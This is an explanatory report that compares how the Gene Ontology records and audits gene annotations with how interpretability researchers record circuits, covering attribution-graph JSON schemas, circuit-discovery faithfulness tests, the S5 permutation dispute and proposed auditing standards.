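*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes et al., 2009) checked 37 enzyme families whose functions were well established by experiment. In Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review by hand, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In three other databases, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups the families belong to. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the annotations in at least one database were wrong. Most of the errors were overpredictions, which assign a more specific function than the evidence supports. The study covered protein databases rather than GO, and enzymes from families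 with many similar members are hard to annotate correctly. However, GO's automatic annotations use the same kind of inference.

The consortium's main remedy is to make copying explicit. In its phylogenetic project, curators study the family tree of a group of genes and mark the branches where a function appeared or disappeared. Genes descended from a branch that gained a function are assigned it too, unless a later branch lost it. Every resulting annotation can be traced to the experiments that support it. According to the consortium, electronic annotations generally can't be traced this way, although they too are ultimately based on experiments or sequences.

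By July 2025, curators had reviewed 11,036 of the 11,952 gene families with experimental annotations. UniProt and the US National Center for Biotechnology Information use software to extend the results to many more genomes. For example, curators may assign a function found in a mouse to a human gene, and software may then assign it to a gene in a third species. The evidence code for the third species marks the annotation as electronic, so users can tell that nobody has checked it.

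GO also runs automatic checks that reject annotations with invalid identifiers, no evidence code or a retracted paper as their reference, and *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* mentions a blacklist of annotations at UniProt. These checks can stop known errors from returning, but they can't detect when a curator has misread a valid paper. The near-zero error rate in Swiss-Prot suggests that expert review works, though it is the most expensive remedy.

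### Well-studied genes and missing annotations

Curators can annotate only what researchers have published, and researchers prefer genes they already know something about. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes et al., 2018) reports that annotations became more unequally distributed among human genes as GO grew. It also reports that the genes researchers linked to diseases in publications tended to be the well-annotated ones, rather than those whose activity changed most in patients. Enrichment analysis can reinforce this pattern, because genes without annotations cannot contribute to any term and so are easy to ignore.

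The phylogenetic project has helped fill gaps in the annotations. Experiments alone provide annotations for 68% of human protein-coding genes, while the second version of the functionome covers 84%. But only 47% have annotations in all three branches, and coverage falls with distance from the animals biologists study most.

| Group | Average share of protein-coding genes with a reviewed annotation |
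|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 78% |
| Fungi | 54% |
| Invertebrates | 49% |
| Bacteria | 49% |
| Plants | 43% |
| Archaea | 35% |

The project can't remove the bias altogether, because each annotation still requires an experiment on at least one related gene.

In GO, a missing annotation means only that nobody has recorded the function, a rule called the open-world assumption. Users often misread it as meaning that the gene lacks the function. If a curator searches the literature thoroughly and finds nothing about a gene's processes, the curator links the gene to the most general term, "biological process", with a date and the code ND, for "no data". Users can then distinguish three cases: no curator has looked, a curator looked and found nothing, and an experiment showed that the gene lacks the function (marked NOT).

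This design is sound, but it works only if people use it. Software that learns to predict gene functions needs negative examples, and because GO has so few NOT annotations, developers may be tempted to use unannotated genes instead. A language model rewarded for agreeing with GO could likewise go unrewarded for a correct answer that no curator has recorded yet. Researchers could also mistake a missing label on a model feature for evidence that the label doesn't apply.

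### Who reads the papers, and who pays

Over the last three years covered by Aleksander and colleagues' update, curators extracted annotations from about 15,000 papers, or roughly 5,000 a year. GO's experimental annotations now draw on more than 185,000 papers. The update has more than 100 authors, mostly from the member databases.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the NIH, is a major funder of GO and its founding databases. The figures below come from the institute's *Genomic Community Resources U24* (2022) and *Genomic Community Resources U24 Program* (2025).

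| Recipient | 2020 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | $2.67 million | $1.88 million | −30% |
| Mouse database | $3.66 million | $2.49 million | −32% |
| FlyBase | $3.34 million | $2.13 million | −36% |
| Yeast database | $1.98 million | $1.30 million | −35% |

These amounts do not add up to the cost of GO, because the three databases do more than GO annotation and other funders contribute. NIH's *Gene Ontology Consortium and Knowledgebase* (2024) puts the whole GO award for 2024 at $2.28 million, so about $400,000 came from sources other than NHGRI. The grant supports the vocabulary, software and coordination, while many of the people who read papers are paid from their own databases' separate grants.

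That arrangement spreads the cost, but GO can lose curators because of decisions unrelated to it. In May 2025, the NIH terminated all its grants to Harvard University, including the one that paid for FlyBase. According to FlyBase, the grant was worth more than $2 million a year and also supported teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge. Harvard paid its FlyBase staff for a few months, then laid off all eight. The Cambridge team continued with donations from European fly laboratories, emergency money from the Wellcome Trust and support from its university.

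FlyBase (2026) reports that NHGRI has since restored funding for the American teams, but not for Cambridge. The Cambridge curators now ask fly laboratories for annual contributions, and warn that without them FlyBase will be "frozen in its current state". A GO editor who is also a FlyBase curator is organising a subscription scheme, according to the International Society for Biocuration's *2026 Excellence in Biocuration Advanced Career Award Recipient* (2026). Subscriptions might save the team, but subscribers would be paying for data that everyone else can download free.

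GO's grant runs until the end of March 2027. NHGRI plans to spend up to $65 million a year on all its shared resources, slightly less than the $68.6 million in awards it lists for 2024. It also plans to concentrate one of its main programmes on operations and maintenance. That programme favours resources with proven use, which should suit an established vocabulary, but it excludes the development of new tools.

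AI could reduce the cost of curation. In an early test in which GO took part, a language model wrote definitions for new terms, and some were plausible but wrong in subtle ways that only the more expert curators noticed. The consortium has since given an AI agent access to a program that validates changes to the vocabulary, and was still evaluating it in late 2025. At that time the consortium did not accept functions that AI predicted from gene sequences, because the predictions were not precise enough. Models have improved quickly since then, and they can read far more than 5,000 papers a year. If they write most of the annotations, curation will be limited by the number of curators expert enough to catch subtle errors.

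### The OBO Foundry

GO covers only genes, but biologists also need terms for things like chemicals, tissues and diseases. In the 2000s, a group that included Ashburner and other GO developers set up the Open Biological and Biomedical Ontologies (OBO) Foundry to apply GO's approach more widely. Its members publish their vocabularies openly, in a common format, with permanent identifiers and written definitions. They also aim for one vocabulary per subject, so that others can reuse its terms instead of inventing their own.

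GO itself borrows in this way. Its fullest edition links to ten other vocabularies, including ones for chemicals, cell types and anatomy. A curator can record that a protein works in the mitochondria of lymphocytes by combining a GO term with one from the Cell Ontology, so GO does not need a separate term for each combination.

Borrowing requires upkeep because each vocabulary changes independently. GO's editors recently worked to match its enzyme terms to two outside classifications. They updated more than 2,000 cross-references, removed over 1,000 terms from that part of the vocabulary, and added an automatic check that each link leads to a valid entry.

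Evidence codes have spread further than most of GO. They grew into a separate vocabulary, the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology, which has more than 2,000 terms and is used by over 60 data resources, according to the OBO Foundry (2025). Researchers who want evidence tags for findings about AI models could start from it, although most of its current terms describe laboratory methods. They could also borrow terms for what features represent. For example, geographic databases already have identifiers for Texas. Only the terms for model components, such as attention heads and residual streams, would have to be new.

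The Foundry's members are now working out how to use AI. At a workshop on AI-assisted curation, participants raised problems with validation, reproducibility and fitting the results into existing standards (OBO Foundry, 2026). In February 2026, developers of LinkML, a language for writing schemas, discussed an "AI covenant" that would define responsible use of AI in building vocabularies.

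## Recording a circuit as a graph

GO-CAMs link separate annotations into a causal model. Attribution graphs similarly link the features active on one prompt. Their files are the closest thing interpretability researchers have to a common format for mechanisms. The circuit-tracer library writes the graphs as JSON, which both Anthropic's graph viewer and Neuronpedia can display.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Hanna and Piotrowski, who were in the company's fellowship programme, and the Neuronpedia integration to Decode Research, which runs the website. According to Lin, Neuronpedia based its schema on Anthropic's original data formats.

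### From a prompt to a pruned graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to generate a graph. For the Dallas prompt, the software takes these steps:

1. It runs the model and saves the attention patterns, the scaling factors of the normalisation steps and the strength of every active transcoder feature.
2. It replaces each MLP's output with the transcoders' reconstruction plus an error term that makes up the difference. The model's output on this prompt therefore stays exactly the same.
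3. It selects the next tokens to explain. By default, circuit-tracer takes the ten most likely, or fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability.
4. It works backwards from these tokens and calculates the direct effect of each earlier node on each later one.

The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate next tokens. Because the software holds attention and normalisation fixed, the effects on a node simply add up. The weight of a link from a source to a target is

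weight = strength of the source × effect on the target per unit of strength

If the Texas feature has a strength of 6 at "Dallas", and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the input of a feature for capital cities, the link between the two features has a weight of 6 × 0.5 = 3.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the software prunes the graph. It first takes the absolute value of each link's weight and divides it by the total for all links into the same target node. The table shows the results for four nodes, using invented weights.

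| Link | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → Texas | 8 | 1 |
| "Dallas" → capital cities | 1 | 0.25 |
| Texas → capital cities | 3 | 0.75 |
| Texas → "Austin" | 2 | 0.25 |
| Capital cities → "Austin" | 6 | 0.75 |

A node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths from the node to the output, where each path counts as the product of its shares. Texas reaches "Austin" directly (0.25) and through capital cities (0.75 × 0.75), so its influence is about 0.81. If A is the whole table of shares as a matrix and I is the identity matrix, the influences between all pairs of nodes are

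B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, circuit-tracer keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence and the smallest set of links that accounts for 98%.

### Metadata, nodes, links and the saved view

A graph file has four parts, and Neuronpedia's schema requires all of them.

| Part | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Short name of the graph, model name, prompt, tokenised prompt | Creator, generator and its version, addresses of the transcoders, generation settings, pruning settings |
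| Nodes | Two identifiers, feature number, layer, token position, type, label | Strength, influence, attention results |
| Links | Source, target, weight | None |
| Saved view | None | Pinned nodes, groups of nodes, selected node |

The fragment below records the four nodes from the example. Their identifiers come from the public Dallas graph, but the weights are the invented ones above.

```json
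"nodes": [
  {"node_id": "E_26865_9", "feature": null, "layer": "E",
   "ctx_idx": 9, "feature_type": "embedding",
   "jsNodeId": "E_26865-9", "clerp": "Dallas"},
  {"node_id": "20_15589_9", "feature": 121843834, "layer": "20",
   "ctx_idx": 9, "feature_type": "per layer transcoder",
   "jsNodeId": "20_15589-0", "clerp": "Texas"},
  {"node_id": "21_5943_10", "feature": 17793573, "layer": "21",
   "ctx_idx": 10, "feature_type": "per layer transcoder",
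   "jsNodeId": "21_5943-0", "clerp": "capital cities"},
  {"node_id": "27_22605_10", "feature": null, "layer": "27",
   "ctx_idx": 10, "feature_type": "logit",
   "jsNodeId": "27_22605-0", "clerp": "Austin"}
],
"links": [
  {"source": "E_26865_9", "target": "20_15589_9", "weight": 8.0},
  {"source": "E_26865_9", "target": "21_5943_10", "weight": 1.0},
  {"source": "20_15589_9", "target": "21_5943_10", "weight": 3.0},
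  {"source": "20_15589_9", "target": "27_22605_10", "weight": 2.0},
  {"source": "21_5943_10", "target": "27_22605_10", "weight": 6.0}
]
```

The identifier "20_15589_9" combines the layer, the feature number and the token position. The same feature is active at "is", where it forms a separate node, "20_15589_10". In a token's node, the middle number is the token's place in the model's vocabulary. The layer "27" marks an output, as Gemma-2-2B's last layer is 25. The "feature" field encodes the layer and feature number as one integer using Cantor pairing.

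The schema leaves several of these fields loosely defined. It doesn't explain how "jsNodeId" differs from "node_id". The "feature_type" field accepts any text, and its four examples include cross-layer transcoders but not per-layer ones. A JSON schema also can't check that a link's source and target exist.

The metadata has similar gaps. The description of the model field, "scan", mentions both the model and the "coders", but Neuronpedia uses the field only for the model. The transcoders belong in optional fields, which could have identified the set that produced the Dallas graph. For generation and pruning settings, the schema suggests names but lets authors add their own, so two laboratories can record the same setting under different names. Two fields are also both called "node_threshold". One records how the author pruned the graph, and the other sets how much of it the viewer shows at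 first.

The saved view, "qParams", contains the researcher's interpretation. In the Dallas graph it has 26 pinned nodes, 19 of them in five groups, including "Texas", "state" and "capital cities / say a capital city". The schema requires the groups to be a list but doesn't define its contents. In this graph, each group is a list containing the group's name followed by its node identifiers. The schema has no field for links between groups, so a program cannot read "Dallas leads to Texas, which leads to Austin" directly from the file. An author could only write it in the optional description.

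A record should also state who or what formed the groups. Ameisen and colleagues grouped nodes by hand, and the right grouping depended on the claim they wanted to illustrate. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce every grouping they needed. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reports that a newer method found groups similar to the manual ones in the Dallas graph, but the comparison was only visual.

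### What the schema leaves out

The schema has no field for the results of interventions or for the original probability of "Austin". A file can contain the Texas group, but not what happened to the output when researchers swapped Texas for California. In a GO-CAM, by contrast, each element has its own evidence.

There is also no field for how well the graph accounts for the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the four-node example, all the influence leads back to "Dallas", so the score is 1. If a quarter of the Texas feature's input came from an error node instead, the score would fall to about 0.80. An auditor can't recalculate the score from a pruned file, because the file lacks the nodes and links that pruning removed.

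Other kinds of model need further fields. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes attribution graphs for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. Each node has a layer and a position, but also a stream (image or text), and each graph belongs to one denoising step. An author could add the stream and step as extra fields, but other programs wouldn't be set up to read them.

### Adding attention to the graph

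In an attention layer, the match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much information moves from the second position to the first. The software freezes these matches, so the basic graph shows what information moved but not why. In the Dallas graph, Texas features at "Dallas" affect features at "is", but the graph doesn't show why attention at "is" went to "Dallas".

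Developers have since extended the method to attention. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reproduced the extension on open models. Neuronpedia's schema now has fields for Lorsa, or low-rank sparse attention, a method that breaks attention into features. One field names the set of attention features. A second lists the pairs of query-side and key-side nodes that contributed most to a match, with a number for each pair's joint contribution. A third describes nodes that appear in these pairs but that pruning removed from the main graph.

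All three fields are optional, so files without them remain valid. However, graph files have no field for the schema version, so if a file has no attention results, a reader can't tell whether the author used an older version or chose not to trace attention. The schema also declares that it follows draft 7 of JSON Schema, but the new fields specify the order of each pair's entries with "prefixItems", a keyword from a later edition. A draft 7 validator would ignore the keyword and accept the number and the node identifiers in any order.

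### Who has shared graphs

By June 2025, about two weeks after the release, Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, according to Lin. Lindsey and colleagues later reported more than 7,000. Most of these probably came from Neuronpedia's own copy of circuit-tracer, so they provide little evidence about whether the format works for other software.

Graphs uploaded to Neuronpedia are better evidence of that, because they come from three groups that had each written their own graph software. The site displays Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Goodfire's graph for GPT-2 Small and EleutherAI's graph for a four-layer model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes training cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and testing them on number comparison, a task for which researchers already knew the circuit.

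The format also lets outsiders write tools without contacting the people who made the graphs. *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* presents a program that counts small recurring patterns of links, such as one node affecting another both directly and through a third. The program works on any attribution graph from Neuronpedia. The post reports that graphs for different kinds of task contain the same basic patterns in different proportions.

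### Why two valid graphs may not be comparable

Pruning can make two graphs of the same computation look very different. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four thresholds. The completeness score in the table is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph explains, with more weight for influential nodes. Inputs from pruned nodes count as unexplained.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
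|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

If one laboratory's graph has a Texas node and another's doesn't, the only difference may be that the second laboratory pruned more nodes. The saved link to the public Dallas graph sets the threshold at 0.6, below any in the table. Hanna and colleagues also limit a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default, which could leave out features on a long prompt before pruning begins.

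Reconstruction error is another source of differences. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, without error terms. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. In an attribution graph, error nodes represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, but nobody can interpret them. Lindsey and colleagues write that many graphs contain too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

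The type of transcoder also changes the shape of the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced it to features in layer 1, because one cross-layer feature can write to every later layer. A program that compared the number of steps would report two different mechanisms. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model has this loop too, the shorter graph misrepresents the model. On another prompt, the two types had similar completeness scores (0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for per-layer) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

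Even graphs made with identical settings describe the replacement model rather than the original. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When they changed activations in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

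### Scoring whole components

Many researchers describe circuits in larger units, such as attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) and whole MLPs. They usually compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one. In the Dallas example, the corrupted prompt could replace Dallas with Oakland, and the measure could be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". To test a link from component u to component v, a researcher replaces what u sends to v with its value from the Oakland prompt and sees how far the measure falls.

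Testing every link separately is slow. ACDC, a method that removes links one at a time, runs the model once for each link it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once:

score(u → v) = (x − x′) · g

Here x is the output of u on the clean prompt, x′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient, which gives how much the measure changes for a small change in the input of v. Barez and colleagues note that EAP needs only two forward runs and one backward run.

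The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits. Its circuit track uses a library that Hanna describes in *Google PhD Fellowship*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a community-wide comparison based on MIB.

CircuitKIT stores a score for each model component rather than for each link between components. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They built it because discovery methods were in separate repositories with incompatible files. All thirteen of its discovery methods produce the same kind of record, which other parts of the toolkit use to test, prune or edit the model.

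| | Attribution graph file | CircuitKIT record |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | One prompt | A task with many prompts |
| Units | Tokens, features, errors, outputs | Heads and MLPs, or their individual neurons |
| Numbers | A weight for each link | A score for each component |
| Discovery method and settings | Optional | Included |
| Meaning of each unit | A label | No labels |
| Test results | No field | In a separate report |

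The CircuitKIT record has stricter requirements for documenting how researchers found the circuit, while the graph file contains more information about what the parts mean. As Hanna points out, component circuits identify the parts that perform a task without explaining what each part represents.

Converting one into the other isn't straightforward. A researcher could store attention heads as nodes in a graph file, since the node type accepts any text, but the weights would mean something different. In an attribution graph, a weight of 3 means that the source adds 3 to the input of the target. In EAP, a score of 3 means that swapping the link's clean value for the corrupted one would lower the measure by an estimated 3. The graph file has no field for the unit of a weight, so a program could mix the two kinds of weight without raising an error.

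Even "neuron" has two meanings within CircuitKIT. By default, an MLP neuron is one of the numbers that the MLP reads from or writes to the residual stream. With another setting, it is one of the MLP's hidden units, which is what most researchers mean by the word. "Neuron 500" is therefore ambiguous unless the record includes that setting.

### How the ablation method changes the ranking

To test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. They can set the other activations to zero, to their average, or to their values on another prompt. CircuitKIT puts the result on a common scale:

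faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the measure from one run. Suppose the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento" is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −3 on the Oakland prompt. If the circuit gives 2.6 with Oakland values everywhere else, its faithfulness is 5.6/7, or 0.8. If the same circuit gives −1 with zeros everywhere else, its faithfulness is 2/7, or about 0.29.

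Gaps of this size occur in practice. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that Gemma-2-2B uses to identify who receives an object. The circuit they found scored 1.00 when they patched the links outside it with values from corrupted prompts, but 0.24 when they set the components outside it to zero. They also ran six discovery methods on GPT-2 Small and compared the results with the 15 attention heads that earlier research had identified for this task.

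| Discovery method | Corrupted values | Zeros | Known heads found, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

EAP-GP ties for first place when the replacement values are corrupted and comes fifth when they are zeros, while CD-T moves from fourth to first. One test also acts on links and the other on whole components, so the replacement value may not explain the entire change. But Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that changing the ablation method alone can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. ACDC scored low partly because the test forced its links into a fixed number of components.

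A record of a faithfulness score needs to include the ablation method, the source of the replacement values, and whether the researchers ablated links or components. CircuitKIT reports several tests instead of one, so readers can see where the results disagree.

### When two circuits are the same

CD-T's circuit reproduces the behaviour in both tests, though it shares no heads with the known circuit and its highest-scoring parts are mostly MLPs. A program that compared lists of the two circuits' parts would find no overlap, but the lists could describe different parts of one mechanism, or the model could have more than one way to do the task.

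The choice of units can also hide a match between two findings. Lindsey and colleagues describe evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, each responding to particular combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up the helix because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry.

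In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several circuits can fit one algorithm, such as "find the state, then find its capital", and several algorithms can fit one circuit. Matching nodes and links therefore cannot establish that two circuits implement the same algorithm. Written interpretations are also hard to match, because researchers can describe one algorithm in many ways.

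Sun and Toneva propose comparing families of implementations instead. By their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list every such model, so they approximate the test:

1. For each of two models, they change parts outside the circuit to create a variant that should still use the same algorithm.
2. They check whether each model's activations are at least as close to its own variant's as to the other model's, using a measure that ignores linear transformations such as rotations.
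3. They repeat this with new variants and count the results.

After n rounds there are 2n comparisons. If s is the number in which a model is at least as close to its own variant, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If every model is always closest to its own variant, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If models are closest to their own variants only half the time, as they would be by chance, s is n and the congruity is 1. With 10 rounds and 15 such results, the congruity is 0.5.

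They first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 model variants of each. Pairs of models with the same program had high congruity, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01. The score can therefore show partial similarity, unlike an exact match between identifiers.

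Sun and Toneva next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of identifying who receives an object. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

A shared record could store such a score as a link between two circuits, together with the test sentences and the method for making variants. The score wouldn't replace the circuit itself, and it doesn't identify the shared algorithm. For the language models in this experiment, Sun and Toneva made variants by changing components that earlier researchers had placed outside the circuit, so an error in that circuit could affect the score.

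The Dallas example would be a natural test, since researchers found a Texas step in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B. But the method requires reading both models' activations and changing their components, so only someone with access to Haiku's internals could run it.

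## Recording the evidence for a claim

Researchers can disagree about a mechanism even when they study the same kind of network on the same task. For example, two teams published conflicting explanations of how small networks combine permutations, and a third team found that each was partly right.

A permutation is a way of reordering a list. A list of five items has 120 permutations, and applying one after another always has the same effect as some single permutation. Together they form the group S5. The networks receive two permutations and have to output the result of combining them. Each neuron in their one hidden layer adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second. It then applies ReLU, so a negative sum becomes zero.

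### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that the networks work with matrices. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, assigns each permutation a matrix ρ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. In their account, the network takes three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two permutations.
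2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined permutation.
3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum is highest when c is the right answer.

ρ(ab) was recovered almost exactly from the hidden layer. Removing the main matrix product from the activations raised the network's loss (a measure of error) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

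Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but argue that its neurons sort permutations into cosets, equal-sized blocks such as "all permutations that send 1 to 5". A neuron's two inputs cancel out when the combined permutation is in its block, so the neuron is active only when the answer is outside it. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of numbers from 1 to 5, are enough to identify the answer. In 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six items, over 99% of neurons followed cosets to some degree, and most did so almost perfectly. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of whether a permutation is odd or even. They also say that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits theirs.

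### What the third team found

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. They also found that the matrices permute a small set of vectors, which both teams had missed. For the matrices that networks learn most often on S5, the set has five evenly spaced vectors. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of them, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

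Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has this form exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions. Each team had therefore correctly described one property of single neurons, but neither had established how the neurons combine. The new account also explains why networks in the first paper used one type of four-dimensional matrix more often than another, because the more common type needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100.

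Wu and colleagues tested how complete an explanation is by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the others. It then calculates how much smaller that lead could be in the real network. If the lead is 5 and could shrink by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

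Across 100 networks, Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. Computing the guarantee took about a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 inputs. The guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the rest, many of which turned out not to fit the explanation. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, but this doesn't prove it wrong, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have translated it into a program too pessimistically.

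They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to confirm the coset account. This time the networks added numbers modulo 53, a task with no useful cosets because 53 is prime.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two sets of inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
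| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results were much the same, so these interventions could not have shown that a network uses cosets.

### What a structured record would have exposed

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan and colleagues attribute this dispute to methodological inconsistencies and use it to argue for auditing standards. But both later teams describe their task and architecture as identical to the first paper's. Fields for the model and data would have matched, so only fields for the explanation and its evidence could have helped.

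| Difference | Field that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues did not fully explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices | Separate evidence for each step |
| Stander and colleagues left out the bias (a fixed number added to each output), which Wu and colleagues found to be large | A role for every part of the network, or the entry "unexplained" |
| Stander and colleagues could not find the matrices that the first team had recovered | Failed tests, each with a link to the original procedure |
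| The coset interventions gave similar results on a network without cosets | A control in which the explanation is known to be false |
| The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors | None, because neither team had noticed this |

Stander and colleagues reported their failed replication, and both teams published their code. A record would mainly have listed the gaps side by side. The control field would probably have been the most useful, since seeing it blank would have encouraged someone to run the test on addition.

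Stander and colleagues added random noise with a mean of −1 and a spread of 1. Wu and colleagues miscopied these values as a mean of 1 and a spread of −1. A spread cannot be negative, and a schema that checked for this would have rejected the entry.

### Claims as nodes, edges, interventions and outcomes

Lan and colleagues want every laboratory to express its claims in the same four parts: nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes. In the Dallas example, the nodes would be the groups for Dallas, for Texas and for "Austin", and the edges would be the links between them. The intervention would be replacing Texas with California, and the measured outcome would be the change in the model's answer.

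They would have each circuit claim report three kinds of outcome. *Preservation* means that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour to within a tolerance set in advance. *Localisation* means that changes inside the circuit reproduce the effect and changes outside it do not. *Minimality* means that every part is needed. They write the last condition as

F(C without k) > F(C), for every part k of circuit C

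This makes sense only if F measures error, so that removing a needed part raises F. But the same discussion also uses F for a score that is higher when the model does better. A record therefore needs a field that states whether higher or lower values are better. Without it, a program could treat the most important parts as useless.

Their proposed protocol has three layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Possible contents |
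|---|---|---|
| Community rules | Set the minimum requirements | A public document that researchers revise, discuss and vote on |
| Schema | Turn the rules into exact definitions | Fields for hypotheses, required tests and measures |
| Machine-readable protocol | Let software check claims | Validation scripts, automatic verifiers and benchmarks |

A rule might require researchers to test a circuit on new prompts. The schema would then have fields for those prompts and the results, and a program would rerun the test and compare its results with the recorded ones.

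Lan and colleagues would also link each claim to what it depends on, even if that is a single chart in another paper. For example, the claim about the Texas step depends on the label "Texas" being right and on the transcoders reproducing the MLPs well enough. If someone found that one of the features responds to Texan law, the system would alert everyone following the claim. The system could also estimate how believable each claim is, but Lan and colleagues treat these scores only as suggestions because people disagree about what a claim depends on and how strongly. Researchers could keep their own versions of the graph.

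The links would also help readers find later criticism. Lan and colleagues describe a researcher who retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The researcher reported this in a comment under a blog post, where readers of the original paper were unlikely to see it.

Most of this is still a plan, and the proposed platform has no users yet. In a demonstration of the language-model tool for checking explanations, a sample explanation passed eight of ten checks and failed the two on random seeds and on ties when removing parts. The tool processes only the text, so it can find missing evidence but can't verify that the reported evidence is correct.

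### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Stander and colleagues' evidence from interventions supported their explanation only if no other mechanism would react in the same way. Lin and Liu call a condition like this an identification assumption and want authors to state it. They borrow the idea from economics, where researchers who make a causal claim have to explain what must be true for their data to support it.

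For patching experiments, they list three common assumptions:

- The circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour.
- Patching does not open a route that the model normally leaves unused.
- The measured output reflects the behaviour in question.

The second assumption can fail in practice. Lin and Liu cite a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's activations along the direction that seemed to represent a feature and got the expected effect, then got the same effect using a direction at right angles to it.

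Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers by asking four questions about each. Two people then answered the same questions about 30 papers. Cohen's kappa measures how closely their answers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Question | Ten papers | Thirty papers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and state its basis? | None did; 2 made an explicit claim without a basis and 8 implied one | 18 to 22 implied one | 0.56 |
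| Does the paper have a section on identification assumptions? | None did; 6 discussed them partly and 4 not at all | None did | 0.26 |
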